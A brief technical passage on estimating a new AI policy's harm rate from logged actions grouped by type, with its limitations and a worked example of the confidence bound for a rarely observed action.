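where $\pi_{new}(a)$ is the share of type $a$ in the replay and $h(a)$ is the share of logged actions of that type that led to harm. This avoids multiplying hundreds of token ratios. But it fails if the new policy's responses are more dangerous than the old policy's responses of the same type, and the types may need to include the kind of request as well.

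In the running example, a replay would show that the new policy takes action B in about 5% of requests, but the log has too few B records to estimate how often B leads to harm. With a single harmless B record, the exact 95% upper limit on that probability is 95%, so B could still contribute as much as 4.75 percentage points to the harm rate. Replaying more requests would not lower this limit, because it depends on the number of B actions whose real consequences the operator could observe.
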